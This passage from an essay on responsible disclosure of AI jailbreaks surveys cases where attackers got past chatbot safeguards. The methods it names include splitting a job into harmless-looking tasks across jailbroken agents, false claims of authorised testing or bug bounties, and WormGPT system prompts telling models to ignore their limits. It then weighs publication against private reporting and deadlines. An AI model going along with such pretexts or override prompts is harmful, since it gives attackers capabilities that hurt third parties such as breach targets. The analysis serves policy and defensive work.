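The espionage case is less clear. According to Latent Space's notes, Pliny predicted the same approach 11 months before Anthropic's disclosure. In this approach, a jailbroken agent directs several others, each of which sees only a harmless-looking piece of the job. A state's hackers could have worked this out themselves, as Pliny did, or read about it. The public record doesn't show which happened, so the prediction supports both sides of the argument equally.

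Criminal chatbots are a different kind of misuse because their operators sell the jailbreak as a service. In June 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two chatbots sold under the name WormGPT. One ran on xAI's Grok and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. The sellers had added system prompts with instructions to ignore the models' usual limits, and at least one prompt included an instruction to answer in character as WormGPT. That instruction closely resembles "Do Anything Now", so the sellers may well have borrowed from public prompts, though the resemblance isn't proof.

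Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite two further cases. The terrorist group Boko Haram reportedly trains its members in jailbreaking so they can troubleshoot weapons, design explosives and plan attacks, and Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. The Boko Haram report is the most worrying of all these cases because people who need training are the most likely to benefit from published techniques.

| Case | How the attackers got past the safeguards | Where the jailbreak came from |
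|---|---|---|
| Extortion of at least 17 organisations, 2025 | Standing instructions that claimed authorised testing | Apparently the attacker's own |
| Espionage against about 30 targets, 2025 | Small tasks and a story about defensive testing | Apparently the attackers' own, though Pliny says the method was predictable |
| Theft from Mexican agencies, reported in 2026 | A bug bounty story, then a playbook | Apparently the attacker's own |
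| WormGPT chatbots, 2025 | System prompts that overrode the usual limits | Unknown, but similar to public persona prompts |
| Boko Haram, reported in 2026 | Jailbreaking techniques taught to members | Unknown |
| Russian cybercriminals, reported in 2026 | Jailbreaks of an unspecified kind | Unknown |

No case in the table has a confirmed link to a public jailbreaking community, but this is only slightly reassuring. An investigator who finds a jailbreak in an attacker's chat history usually can't tell whether the attacker invented it, bought it or copied it from Reddit. Developers also choose which cases to publish, and they tend to favor those involving sophisticated attackers over those where someone pasted in a prompt and asked for help with a scam.

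Developers could produce better evidence by searching flagged conversations for Pliny's signature line of symbols and counting how many of the users who included it went on to ask for something dangerous. No developer seems to have published such a count. It would miss people who removed the line, but it would be far more informative than the few anecdotes available now.

### When a faster fix is worth the exposure

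Some simple arithmetic helps to show what the argument turns on. Suppose *n* malicious people already know a technique, and publishing it would give it to *m* more. The developer would fix it *P* days after a private report or *Q* days after a public post. If each of these people does about the same harm per day, publication reduces the total only when

(*n* + *m*) × *Q* < *n* × *P*.

In a hypothetical case, ten attackers know a jailbreak that the developer would fix 60 days after a private report or six days after a public post. Reporting it privately allows 600 attacker-days of misuse. Publishing it allows less only if it brings in fewer than 90 new attackers. A popular post on X might reach a hundred thousand people, so publishing would reduce misuse only if fewer than one in a thousand of them misused the jailbreak.

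If a developer ignores private reports, *P* is very large and publication looks much better. Pliny's argument is strongest in this case. But if the developer can't fix the problem, *Q* is no smaller than *P*, and publication only adds attackers. The days should also be counted until the developer has a fix that survives rewording, since a patch that blocks one version of a prompt may not slow anyone down for long.

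Developers have acted quickly after both public and private reports. OpenAI took down GODMODE GPT within hours, and Anthropic retrained Fable 5's classifier about two weeks after Amazon's private report. Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) describes the testing behind the retraining as joint work with the government and Amazon. Few hobbyists' reports will get that much attention, so the speed of Anthropic's repair is a poor guide to *P* in an ordinary case.

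Uplift doesn't appear in the inequality because it would multiply both sides equally, but it determines how much is at stake. If the jailbreak adds nothing to what existing tools provide, every attacker-day does zero harm, and publication only embarrasses the developer. If it adds a great deal, a mistake in estimating *m* could be disastrous. For a biological weapon, one capable person might be enough, and a fix the following week would not help.

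Those existing tools include open-weight models. In the podcast's notes, Pliny and John V dismiss locking down hosted models as futile because open-source ones are "right behind". They are right about any task that an open-weight model already does equally well. The Amazon technique is an example, since Anthropic reported that the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5. An attacker could have used Kimi without the risk of losing an account.

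"Right behind" still leaves a gap, and the most dangerous jailbreaks would be those that unlock abilities only the leading models have. Anthropic says it tries to block Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find. A prompt that defeated that safeguard would give attackers an ability they could not get by downloading a model. The gap also changes over time, so a technique that would be reckless to publish today may be harmless in a year, even if nobody has fixed it.

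### What software deadlines can and cannot settle

Software security researchers have long set deadlines to deal with companies that don't act on private reports. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days for a fix. CERT/CC, the American coordination centre, normally allows 45. After the deadline, the researcher can publish even if the company has done nothing.

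Some AI researchers have adopted the idea. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its own deadline in August 2026. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* generally limits the delay to 60 days after Transluce notifies the developer, unless both agree to extend it and the developer is making a good-faith effort. Transluce may also warn other developers whose models could have the same flaw. It may give no advance notice to companies that retaliate against researchers or have no reasonable disclosure policy.

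The deadline applies to what Transluce calls security vulnerabilities, which include universal jailbreaks and serious weaknesses in cyber or biological safeguards. A flaw qualifies only if it has a specific, feasible technical fix. Transluce decides case by case how to handle most other failures of model behaviour, partly based on whether the problem is an unsolved scientific one.

The distinction is sensible, but some jailbreaks will fall on both sides of it. A universal jailbreak may be severe enough for the deadline and still have no specific fix, because it works through an ability that the developer wants to keep. Anthropic's draft severity scale treats the lack of a near-term fix as a reason to raise a jailbreak's rating. A 60-day deadline is meant to hurry a company that could act, so it is much less useful when the company doesn't know how to fix the problem.

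Software researchers sometimes publish flaws that nobody can fix. In June 2026 the security firm Paradigm Shift released working code for an attack on the A12 and A13 chips in older iPhones. Letem světem Applem's *Bezpečnostní noční můra pro Apple* (2026) explains that no update can repair the flaw because it involves code that Apple writes into the chip during manufacture. Paradigm Shift told Apple first and worked with the company on publication.

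That precedent supports jailbreakers less than it might seem to. The attack works over a USB connection, so the attacker needs the phone, and owners who know about the flaw can guard the phone or replace it. A jailbreak prompt can be used remotely, and it often endangers people who have never used the model, such as the targets of a cyberattack, who can't protect themselves by reading about the prompt.

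The usual argument for disclosing software vulnerabilities is weaker for chatbot jailbreaks. Anthropic cites the security community's long-held view that disclosure helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders learn what to fix. With ordinary software, those defenders may include thousands of organisations that need to install a patch or change a setting. But usually only the developer can repair a hosted chatbot's safeguards, and a private report gives it everything it needs to start.

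Once a fix holds, however, there is less reason to keep a jailbreak secret than there would be for a flaw in ordinary software, unless the technique still works on other companies' models. Many customers take months to install a software patch, and attackers can study the patch to work out what it fixed. Updating a hosted model, by contrast, immediately protects everyone who might be harmed through it.

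Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a compromise. Researchers would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but could tell governments and other affected developers straight away, and could describe their work publicly in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. An independent body would grade the reports, coordinate the fixes and publish how long each developer took. This would give the public most of the benefits of open publication without giving criminals a ready-made prompt. It would not satisfy jailbreakers who want the data to study and build on.

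### The technique Pliny withheld

On 24 July 2026, Pliny claimed to have a universal technique that had worked on every model tested, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable. Pliny declined to release it, citing a fear of more model bans. The decision was surprising because Pliny is known for posting prompts within hours of a launch and for refusing work that has to stay secret.

No developer or independent tester seems to have confirmed the claim, and no developer has announced a fix for the technique. There is good reason to be cautious, because SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic had disputed Pliny's claim about Fable 5 the month before. It is also unclear what Pliny meant by "universal".

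The claim could still be true, however. The UK institute's experts had reportedly broken GPT-5.6 repeatedly before its launch. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which FAR.AI published five days after Pliny's announcement, reports that public techniques failed to break GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, but this doesn't show whether an unpublished technique would have worked.

Pliny's fear of bans had some basis. Fable 5 had returned only three weeks earlier, and AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* says the US government also restricted access to GPT-5.6. But the order against Fable 5 followed a private report, so keeping a technique off X wouldn't guarantee that there would be no further orders. Even without the prompt, the announcement might have been enough to alarm officials who believed Pliny.

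Withholding the technique kept it from criminals who had not already found it. It also meant developers could not train their models against it unless Pliny sent it to them privately, and there is no public sign of that. Pliny's stated reason for withholding it was the risk of losing access to models. Someone worried mainly about misuse would instead want developers to have the technique as soon as possible.

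By then Pliny could report some jailbreaks privately on terms that came close to meeting the usual demand for openness. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic's new programme for Fable 5 cyber jailbreaks requires no non-disclosure agreement, lets researchers publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and lets them warn other developers. It pays nothing and covers only cybersecurity. The same month, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that submits reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC's coordination process, though developers can still decline to take part.
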